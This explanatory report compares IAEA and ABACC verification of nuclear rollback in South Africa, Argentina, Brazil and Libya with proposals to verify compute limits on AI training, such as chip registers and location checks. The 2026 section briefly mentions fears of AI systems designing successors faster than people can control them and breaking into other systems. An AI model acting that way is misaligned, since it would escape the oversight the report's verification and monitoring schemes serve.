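# Verifying nuclear rollback and proposals for verifying limits on AI computing

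## Verifying that a state has stopped: nuclear programmes and AI training

In a nuclear rollback, a state gives up a nuclear weapons programme, or activities that kept the option of one open. South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Libya did this between about 1989 and 2004. In each case other governments wanted more than an announcement, because a state that says it has stopped may have kept some uranium, a workshop or the drawings it would need to start again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system whose inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world, did most of the checking.

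AI governance researchers study this history because they face a similar question. If states or companies agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, how would anyone else know they were complying? The field calls the party that must show compliance the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. No international agreement has yet subjected an AI developer to such a check, so people debating whether it could work rely heavily on older agreements, especially nuclear ones.

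### Safeguards, and what a declaration can leave out

Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and measurements by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In the routine described by Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, compare the layout of the buildings with the plans and keep the site under surveillance between visits. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and on its own more limited information, and it then has to get into the suspect site. Access is much easier in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' rights.

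The two jobs check two properties of a declaration, correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is as described, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs on the list. For example, an imaginary state declares 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in one vault and 40 kilograms in another. HEU is uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, against less than 1 percent in nature; weapons usually use about 80 percent or more. Inspectors open both vaults, weigh and sample everything, and find 140 kilograms at the stated enrichment. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because the state also has 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, in a disused mine. Inspectors cannot find that uranium by checking the vaults, however carefully they do it.

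For decades the IAEA concentrated on declared nuclear facilities. Baker's review finds that this older system repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though the states concerned either abandoned their programmes or had them exposed before they had a weapon. Iraq came close to having one despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Baker counts no known major failure of the strongest version since. This is encouraging, but the record contains at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and it would not include a violation that everyone missed.

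### What each state had to prove

South Africa built six bombs and took them apart before the IAEA began to inspect its whole programme in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them publicly only in 1993. The country therefore had to prove a largely historical claim, that the HEU it now showed inspectors, plus any it could otherwise account for, was all it had ever made.

Argentina and Brazil built no nuclear weapons, but each had a programme to enrich uranium (raise its share of U-235) outside full safeguards. Each had to convince the other and the rest of the world that its enrichment plants would not make weapons material and that it had no others. They set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, to verify this.

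Libya had bought weapon drawings and parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. When it renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it was still far from running enough centrifuges for a weapon. It had to prove that it had given up everything it had bought, and most of the sensitive equipment left the country.

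These tasks are quite different, and some carry over to AI better than others. Libya could give up its centrifuges because it had no other pressing use for them. A company that accepted a limit on training would go on using its chips, which makes its case closer to that of Argentina and Brazil, which kept their enrichment plants.

### What a limit on AI training would restrict

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, and developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums or multiplications. AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that do this work, perform them at a known maximum rate, so the size of a run follows from the hardware:

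total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

For illustration, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent of that peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. A common approximation for today's language models is six FLOP per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data, so a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data also takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

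Proposals count chips because of the first formula. A developer with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 would need about two and a half years for the same run. So a verifier who knows how many chips a developer has, and how fast they are, can calculate the most compute the developer could have used in a given period.

That is an upper limit, and it doesn't show what the chips were doing. Training a model and running a finished one for customers (inference) both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same chips do both. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, notes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A rule against large training runs therefore forbids one use of hardware that is legal to own and mostly used for legal work.

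Proposals differ in what they would forbid. Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it, with no cap on the size of a run. Baker imagines a stricter rule, under which an independent safety auditor would have to approve certain high-risk runs before they began, and another under which training must stop if a model's skill at cyberattack reaches an agreed level. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, adds in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that a prover might have to show that certain chips are doing only inference, or that training follows agreed code and data. The firm has a stake in what verification requires, but its examples show that "a limit on training" could mean several different things to a verifier.

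### The nuclear comparison

The case for comparing nuclear programmes and AI training starts with a bottleneck in each. Baker points out that getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple, which is why safeguards track the material. Advanced AI chips play a similar role in the largest training runs. Developers need thousands of them, few companies can make them, and they can be counted individually. A large cluster is also hard to hide completely, since it needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity.

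Baker claims that, given certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying a treaty on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear verifiers have already managed. Baker counts a difficulty as managed if a nuclear verification system faced one at least as great, and states adopted the system anyway and it worked. The precedents come from non-proliferation treaties, arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests.

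A state might dislike revealing where its data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for non-proliferation. Verification of AI limits lacks a precedent, but the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections began with research reactors and later extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

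Baker's argument depends heavily on these preparations. Someone has to develop a secure, affordable way to inspect chips without exposing the user's data, and Baker relies on a design that the researcher Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. States also have to build a first, incomplete verification system that they can extend quickly if political will appears. Baker conceded in 2023 that governments would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority.

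*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian strategic weapons, the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Its first conclusion is that verification is essential. The biological convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union, though a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed the work.

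Inspection powers had limits in the other cases too. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors followed. The IAEA can only report a violation, and the UN Security Council decides on sanctions. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. With five cases that differ in so many ways, it is hard to say how much verification contributed to the different outcomes. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, observes that biological work is unusually hard to inspect, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. This difficulty may partly explain the lack of biological inspections.

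Daley places a cluster of AI chips somewhere between the fermenter and a missile silo, which is large, fixed and easy to recognise. He accepts the nuclear comparison only as "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholarship can help with questions such as what inspectors must see, what else they will learn while looking, and how much doubt a government should tolerate. It gives less reassurance that rivals will want an agreement at all. Some nuclear treaties rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI might become a lasting monopoly, the leading state has no comparable reason to hold back.

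His other objection applies directly to Baker, who takes the difficulties one at a time and finds a precedent for each. Daley thinks the difficulties make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and these more intrusive checks revive the fear of espionage. AI adds to the problem, because better analysis of monitoring data can also reveal more about a rival's schedules and weak points. Daley argues for this effect but does not measure it, though there is a nuclear example of the political part. In early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismology offered no way to determine which number was right. The treaty that followed left out underground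 tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track, whereas a chip in a crate emits nothing distinctive. Nuclear material and chips both have civilian uses, but chips have far more, across most of the economy, so a verifier has much more legitimate activity to sort through. The threshold for chips also moves, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a model of a given ability, whereas physics roughly fixes how much HEU a bomb needs. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities from extra compute at inference, without a new training run.

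The most awkward difference is probably that models can be copied. A state that ships its HEU abroad no longer has it, but a developer that deletes a model in front of an inspector may still have another copy that works just as well. (Libya's weapon drawings raised the same problem on a small scale.) A verifier who discovers a forbidden run after it has finished can therefore prevent little, and Daley concludes that monitoring has to work while training is still under way.

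### Where things stood in December 2026

No binding agreement between states limits training compute. In August 2026, Daley had to construct a hypothetical one to discuss how verification would work. But by then the position of the people who build the models had changed.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster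 than people can understand or control them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

The signatories asked for tools and did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also quotes OpenAI's position as a company that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. A company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed party that could verify that a slowdown was really happening. That is some evidence against Baker's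 2023 worry that AI security was too low a priority for anyone to accept burdensome checks, although it comes from developers' staff and not from governments.

The American government's main response so far has been of another kind. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

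- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and works to keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
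- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

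The accord lacks nearly everything needed to verify a limit on training. None of its four layers caps compute or calls for a count of chips, and it places no obligation on China or any other state. External auditors, hired by the companies themselves, will examine whether a company's controls work, but a company could pass that examination at any scale of training. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives 31 December as the date for hiring the auditors, with standards for the controls and reviews by company boards to follow in January.

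## Checking that a declaration is complete: South Africa's uranium and the count of AI chips

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September. On 30 October it submitted its initial report, the list of nuclear material that every state must give the IAEA after such an agreement takes effect. The list included hundreds of kilograms of HEU. Much of it had been in six bombs and the core of a seventh, and technicians had finished melting it down ten days before the agreement took effect. South Africa did not explain where the HEU came from or what it had been for, and it had no duty to do so.

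Checking that the list was correct was fairly routine, but checking that it was complete was harder. Before 1991 the IAEA had inspected only a few South African sites, and the plant that made the HEU was not one of them. That plant had stopped work in February 1990, and it was partly dismantled by the time inspectors had to work out how much HEU it had produced over 15 years.

### The inspectors' first answer

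The pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria took in natural uranium and split it into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one, called the tails. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys U-235, so the amount that went in should equal the amount in everything that came out. Inspectors call this comparison a material balance. If some U-235 is missing from the output, either the measurements were wrong or someone has hidden uranium.

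South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors thought these were insufficient, so South Africa added accounting records, figures for past transfers of uranium and data on electricity use since 1980. Safeguards rules require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the plant's U-235 balance and suggested that poor measurement of the tails might explain it. Overall, the inspectors found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, and the report does not mention a weapons programme.

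The inspectors had come close to finding one. Acting on a tip, they asked to see Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a corrugated-metal building that their hosts said the Air Force used for storage and as a workshop. They took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had indeed never carried out a test at Vastrap, but by 1977 it had dug two test shafts there.

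President de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. The inspectors may have guessed already, because South Africa had far more HEU than its research reactor could explain. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in *South Africa*, an interview transcript from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), that they would otherwise have had to raise the matter themselves. He was speaking years later, but the inference from the HEU is an obvious one. The disclosure did not overturn the 1992 conclusion, which concerned whether uranium was missing from the list. A list can include all of a state's uranium without revealing that some of it used to be in bombs.

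### What the uranium balance could show

South Africa kept the amount of HEU secret, on the grounds that all of it was in one place. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated it from figures that South African officials had released and a few from other sources. The plant had left about 370,643 kilograms of tails. Their average U-235 content was 0.456 percent, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.071 percentage points. So:

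U-235 in the tails = 370,643 kg × 0.00456 ≈ 1,690 kg

one standard deviation = 370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

two standard deviations ≈ 526 kg

To calculate how much U-235 went into the HEU, an inspector subtracts the U-235 in the tails and other products from the U-235 in the feed. Any error about the tails therefore passes almost unchanged into the answer. Cochran's best estimate was that the HEU contained 758 kilograms of U-235, so at two standard deviations the true figure could be anywhere from about 230 to 1,280 kilograms. Cochran reckons that 735 kilograms of 90 percent HEU would make 12 bombs, or about 55 kilograms of U-235 each. At that rate, 526 kilograms is enough for about nine. (The abstract gives 256 kilograms for two standard deviations, but the text and the arithmetic give 526.)

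The uncertainty was so large because the plant's managers saw little value in the tails, and nobody had weighed or analysed them accurately. The tails were stored in about 600 cylinders that had been filled in layers, and their U-235 content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years.

The discrepancy itself was much smaller. South African officials had said publicly that 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual figure, which puts it below about 105 kilograms. Cochran guesses that it was above 88, since otherwise they would have said six times. That is enough for about two bombs but well within the measurement error, so it was not a sign of cheating. It gave little reassurance, though, because the balance might have looked much the same if South Africa had hidden enough HEU for several bombs. Cochran adds that measuring the tails better could as easily have increased the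 discrepancy as reduced it.

### A second estimate from the operating records

The inspectors needed a method that did not depend on the tails, so an enrichment specialist on the team used the old records and a hand calculator to reconstruct the plant's history. The records showed when the plant was running, which stages were available, how much electricity it drew, and what went in and out. South African scientists explained the chemical losses specific to their process. From this, the specialist estimated how much HEU the plant could reasonably have made.

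In PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, the specialist recalls reaching this figure before learning what South Africa had declared. The order matters because the reconstruction involved many judgements about losses and downtime, and knowing the declared figure could easily have biased them towards it.

The records could also have been forgeries. The team took samples out of the country, and the FBI and agencies elsewhere dated the paper and ink. Their results all matched the dates on the documents. The specialist had never doubted the records, because thousands of pages had made the habits of individual record-keepers recognisable.

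By September 1993 the inspectors had made four more visits and had substantially reduced the discrepancy. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993), they found it "reasonable to conclude" that the U-235 balance was consistent with the feed, and that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared HEU. An audit of transfers indicated that all the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had been returned. A discrepancy at a second plant, designed for low-enriched uranium, remained unresolved, and the inspectors had given it lower priority.

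This is fairly strong evidence, because the two methods had different weaknesses and South Africa gave inspectors access to every site they asked for. It's hard to say exactly how strong, because outsiders cannot calculate how much HEU the second method could have missed. The IAEA did not publish the size of the remaining discrepancy or the margin of error on the plant's capacity.

### What the inspectors could not check

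South Africa finished destroying most of the weapons programme's classified documents on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech. Kelley (2023), the weapons engineer on the IAEA's visits, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that a first lesson for future cases is not to destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly. But there are good reasons not to keep bomb designs, and the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining records once they had finished with them. Perricos remembers trucks carrying papers into the desert to be burned. The loss harmed the history of the weapons more than the uranium count, because the HEU records survived in enough detail to match the accounts of the agency that had supplied the uranium.

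Foreign suppliers were off limits too. Kelley considers this reasonable because South Africa had been under sanctions and disclosure could have led to prosecutions. Kelley also reports that the restriction did not prevent a resolution. It did leave a gap in the balance, because the pilot plant had used some imported natural uranium as feed and the inspectors could not see the shipping documents for it. They had to rely on South Africa's own records for that part of the input.

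In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost many of its own files on the day-to-day work. Kelley reports that when staff found some of them in 2008, the files were shredded. Perricos's notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and he does not know what became of them. Anyone who doubts the 1993 conclusion would now find the work very difficult to repeat.

Full assurance also took much longer than two years. The IAEA's strongest finding about a state, its "broader conclusion", is that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any it might have failed to declare. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that South Africa first received this conclusion for 2010. It had accepted an Additional Protocol eight years earlier.

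### A register of AI chips

A limit on AI training raises the same problem, since a developer may have more chips than it declares. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would start from the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so an international consortium could monitor their production lines and establish the total output. The consortium would then follow the chips:

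- It tracks each silicon wafer from the factory to the companies that cut it up and package the chips. If anything goes missing on the way, the last holder is responsible.
- When a finished chip reaches its owner, the consortium enters the chip's permanent ID and the owner's name in a register.
- Owners report resales and broken chips. Inspectors test the register by checking a random sample of chips.

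Each chip has its own number, so a register has nothing like the 0.071-point uncertainty in the tails. It can still be wrong, especially where working chips could pass as waste. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers, each with room for 60 AI chips, and reports that 70 percent of the chips work. If the true share is 71 percent, 60,000 working chips never appear in the register. Owners could similarly report working chips as broken. South Africa's managers paid little attention to their tails because the tails were worth so little, and a chip verifier should probably insist on seeing the rejects.

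The larger gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of these AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The industry has sold many more since. A verifier would have to reconstruct their ownership from factory, sales and shipping records, much as the IAEA reconstructed the pilot plant's output. The IAEA could do that only because South Africa had kept its records three times as long as the rules required. An agreement on AI may be years away, but governments could already require chipmakers and distributors to keep their records, at little cost.

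South Africa also had a single plant that produced all its HEU, whereas AI chips come from more than one supply chain. Huawei designs its own chips and Chinese factories make them, so inspectors could not count them from Nvidia's sales records. Shavit suggests that governments could detect new factories by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. That works less well if a country builds its own machines. A worldwide total would therefore need China's cooperation, and inspectors in Chinese factories as well as in Taiwanese and American ones.

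Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The counterpart of a nuclear inventory is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec gives the highest rating to a public database of shipping data, company announcements, research papers and news reports, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. These ratings are one author's judgements of how easy the tools would be to introduce.

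A hardware list is only another declaration, and it could leave things out, as South Africa's might have. Krawec argues that comparing separate streams of information helps in checking whether a declaration is complete. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with everything else it can learn, including from other governments.

### Finding chips after they are sold

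The simplest way to check a register is to send inspectors to count the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international agreement to halt or limit AI development, notes in its *Summary* of verification methods that inspectors could do this almost immediately with existing technology. They could also check chips for tampering and install cameras. But they can count chips only in buildings they know about and can enter.

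A chip could also report its own location. Trusted servers send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to have another device in the right place answer instead.

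The United States may soon require checks of this kind, though its aim is to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips sold abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and location signals as possible methods. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and nobody put it in writing.

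As of early December the bill had not become law. Congress moved in July to put it into the annual defence bill with two other export measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure seems likely to become law. Nvidia is moving in the same direction, and has announced that cloud companies outside the United States must install its software for tracking processors.

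The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and one type of check would satisfy it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic", which would let an owner move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. South Africa promised the IAEA access to any place at any time, and Perricos considers access the most important thing an inspector can have.

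Even a strict version of the Act would provide only part of the checking that a training limit needs. It would cover American chips abroad, but not chips in the United States or chips made by Huawei. At most, it could provide experience with tracking and a partial list of who has which chips.

It is unclear how many chips have already been diverted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China. In March the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology there, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet that drew on NBC News. If the whole sum was spent on servers at $40,000 per chip, a rough assumption, this case alone would involve about 60,000 chips.

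### How many missing chips would matter

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has 10 million AI chips and that a register accounts for 99 percent of them. The other 100,000 can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at full use for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about a hundred times the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the 90-day training run in the earlier example. At the more realistic 40 percent of peak, the missing chips could finish that run in nine days. Ruling out a secret run of that size over 90 days would require a register that misses no more than about 10,000 chips, or one in a thousand. In South Africa, a discrepancy of more than 10 percent of the estimated HEU amounted to enough material for about two bombs.

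Missing chips are in one way less of a problem than missing HEU. HEU is dangerous even in a disused mine, but chips are useful for a large training run only if someone brings many of them together and connects them. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Utility records or satellite images of waste heat might reveal such a site. Electricity data helped the IAEA in a similar way, because a forger would have had to keep them consistent with the other records. The check is weaker if the owner spreads the chips over many ordinary-looking sites and accepts slower training.

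Intelligence agencies and defectors might also point inspectors to a hidden cluster, but such tips may not be enough. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned Washington about the construction at Vastrap. Inspectors went to the right place in the desert 15 years later but still did not report the shafts.

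## Choosing inspectors and removing equipment: Argentina, Brazil and Libya

South Africa opened its sites to the IAEA's own staff, whereas Argentina and Brazil began by using each other's nuclear engineers as inspectors. By then they had shown each other their most sensitive plants, with a Brazilian delegation visiting Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and Argentine specialists visiting Brazil's centrifuge plant at Iperó in 1988.

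In July 1990 Argentina and Brazil asked their technical staff to draw up common accounting rules. The Brazilian official Marco Marzo recalls in *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, that the plan then was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other. Nobody had told the technical staff about a new agency or a role for the IAEA. In January 1991 the two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material, and started inspections before they had a treaty.

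### How ABACC works

The treaty followed on 18 July 1991. Both countries promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC to check. The promise also covers military sites, which matters because Brazil's navy ran the plant at Iperó.

A common accounting system gives everyone who handles nuclear material the same duties in both countries. Plant operators keep records and report to their national authority, which reports to ABACC. ABACC then sends inspectors to compare the reports with the material.

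ABACC calls on about 50 specialists from each country instead of keeping a permanent corps of inspectors, and sends them to inspect plants in the other country. According to Marzo, the usual team pairs a safeguards specialist, who checks the books and measurements, with someone who works in the same kind of plant and looks for undeclared design changes. Each country's laboratories also analyse uranium samples from the other.

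The IAEA became involved through a four-party agreement with the two states and ABACC, signed in December 1991 and in force since March 1994. It requires the two agencies to reach independent conclusions and to avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo points out that these aims conflict, and complains of five or six inspectors crowding into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. But the IAEA's inspections are useful because two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations, and other governments would otherwise have to rely on their word.

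ABACC carried out 11 inspections in 1992 and 144 in 1995. Its *Messages from the Secretaries* counts 1,000 inspections by 2000 and 3,000 by 2018. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), written by ABACC staff, puts the total above 3,500. It reports about 167 inspections and visits to 76 facilities in 2023, which took 874 inspector-days, including travel and paperwork. The 144 inspections in 1995 took 1,489 inspector-days, so a typical inspection now takes about half as much work.

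Some of these visits are unannounced. From 1995 ABACC made such inspections at the naval enrichment plant, where the operator could delay the inspectors by at most two hours. Marzo's Argentine colleague would tell him only that a visit was likely within the next four weeks, and then arrange it without him. When one operator refused to give inspectors some information, ABACC's secretary faxed the four members of its governing commission, two from each country. The matter reached the president of the country concerned, and ABACC had its answer within a week. Marzo contrasts this with the IAEA, whose board might not meet for three months.

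Marzo worked for ABACC, so a favorable view of it is to be expected. Still, Argentina and Brazil have kept the system going for more than 30 years. No one is known to have tried to divert material during that time, so it is hard to tell how well the system would work against a determined attempt.

### What Brazil kept covered

Inspectors can learn industrial secrets while they verify a site. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at Resende, its commercial enrichment plant in the state of Rio de Janeiro, saying it had to protect its design from industrial espionage. The IAEA asked to see the machines in 2004 and Brazil refused. They compromised that November, and the centrifuges stayed covered but inspectors could see the pipes and valves around them.

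The panels hide how a centrifuge works, but inspectors can still measure the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. They weigh the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and take samples to find its share of U-235. Then they can calculate a material balance like the one in South Africa, with much better data on the tails. The pipes matter because an operator could rearrange them to enrich the same uranium further, or add a connection for undeclared uranium. Wiping surfaces for stray particles can also reveal enrichment above the declared level. But inspectors can't see the machines directly, which makes it harder to judge how much the plant could produce.

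A broader objection is that neither Argentina nor Brazil has adopted an Additional Protocol. A chronology of ABACC by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, records no such step by either country, though its latest entries date from 2024 and NTI stopped updating the page in April 2026. Ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material, and a factory that makes centrifuges contains none. An Additional Protocol would require each country to declare such a factory. A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so inspectors might find the first sign of one at the factory that makes them. Marzo expected both countries to refuse if the IAEA asked to visit such a factory.

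The usual reply is that the four-party agreement serves the same purpose as the protocol. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, accepted it as an alternative to the protocol for countries that want to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology. That decision concerned trade and gave inspectors no new access. Brazil has also long argued that the nuclear-armed states should disarm further before others accept more inspection. Marzo adds that so few people in either country know how to enrich uranium, and they meet so often, that a secret project would probably come to light. This is plausible, but it relies on colleagues noticing the project and reporting it.

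### Libya hands over its equipment

In October 2003 Britain and other states intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programme. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page outline of more than 20 years of undeclared nuclear work and promised to act as if it already had an Additional Protocol.

Libya also disclosed a set of drawings for a nuclear weapon, which Western intelligence agencies had not known about. The IAEA sent a French weapon engineer and an American one, Kelley, who had also inspected South Africa's programme. They had one day to study the drawings before these went to the United States and Britain, because the IAEA had no secure way to store them.

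The engineers used that day to list the equipment and materials, such as machine tools and high explosives, that Libya would need to make the parts in the drawings. They then spent about 30 person-days looking for these at some 20 sites, including universities, missile factories and explosives plants. Libya had declared that it had done no work on building a weapon, and the engineers judged this to be largely true.

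Their search had limits. They chose the sites together with the Libyan board that had run the weapons programme, and government drivers took them there, so they could not make surprise visits. No other government briefed them. Everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, though the country is well over 1,000 kilometres across. Libya also refused to hand over political and financial papers, apparently because they would have exposed corruption. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) warned that missing documents limited the agency's ability to confirm that Libya's declarations were complete.

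Removing the equipment was quicker. On 27 January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. Between 28 February and 9 March an IAEA team watched the removal of more centrifuge equipment and put seals on HEU reactor fuel being returned to Russia. The United States also took the specialised machine tools Libya had bought to make its own centrifuges.

Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. By December 2003 it had received two, along with "a considerable number of parts", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. It had also ordered 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride from the smugglers, but the IAEA records only three cylinders, two holding about 25 kilograms each and one holding about 1,600. The two small cylinders went to the United States, as did material from an older purchase, containing 39 kilograms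 of uranium. Kelley reports that a cylinder filled in North Korea, presumably the large one, also left Libya.

### What stayed behind

Some of Libya's missile factories had vacuum induction furnaces, which can melt enough uranium for a bomb. The furnaces stayed because they were not melting uranium and the factories needed them for other work. The IAEA briefly put the factories on its inspection list, then removed them because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley regards this as a serious mistake, since the IAEA gave up an unimpeded chance to keep monitoring a key capability. In South Africa, the IAEA kept checking comparable machines until 2004.

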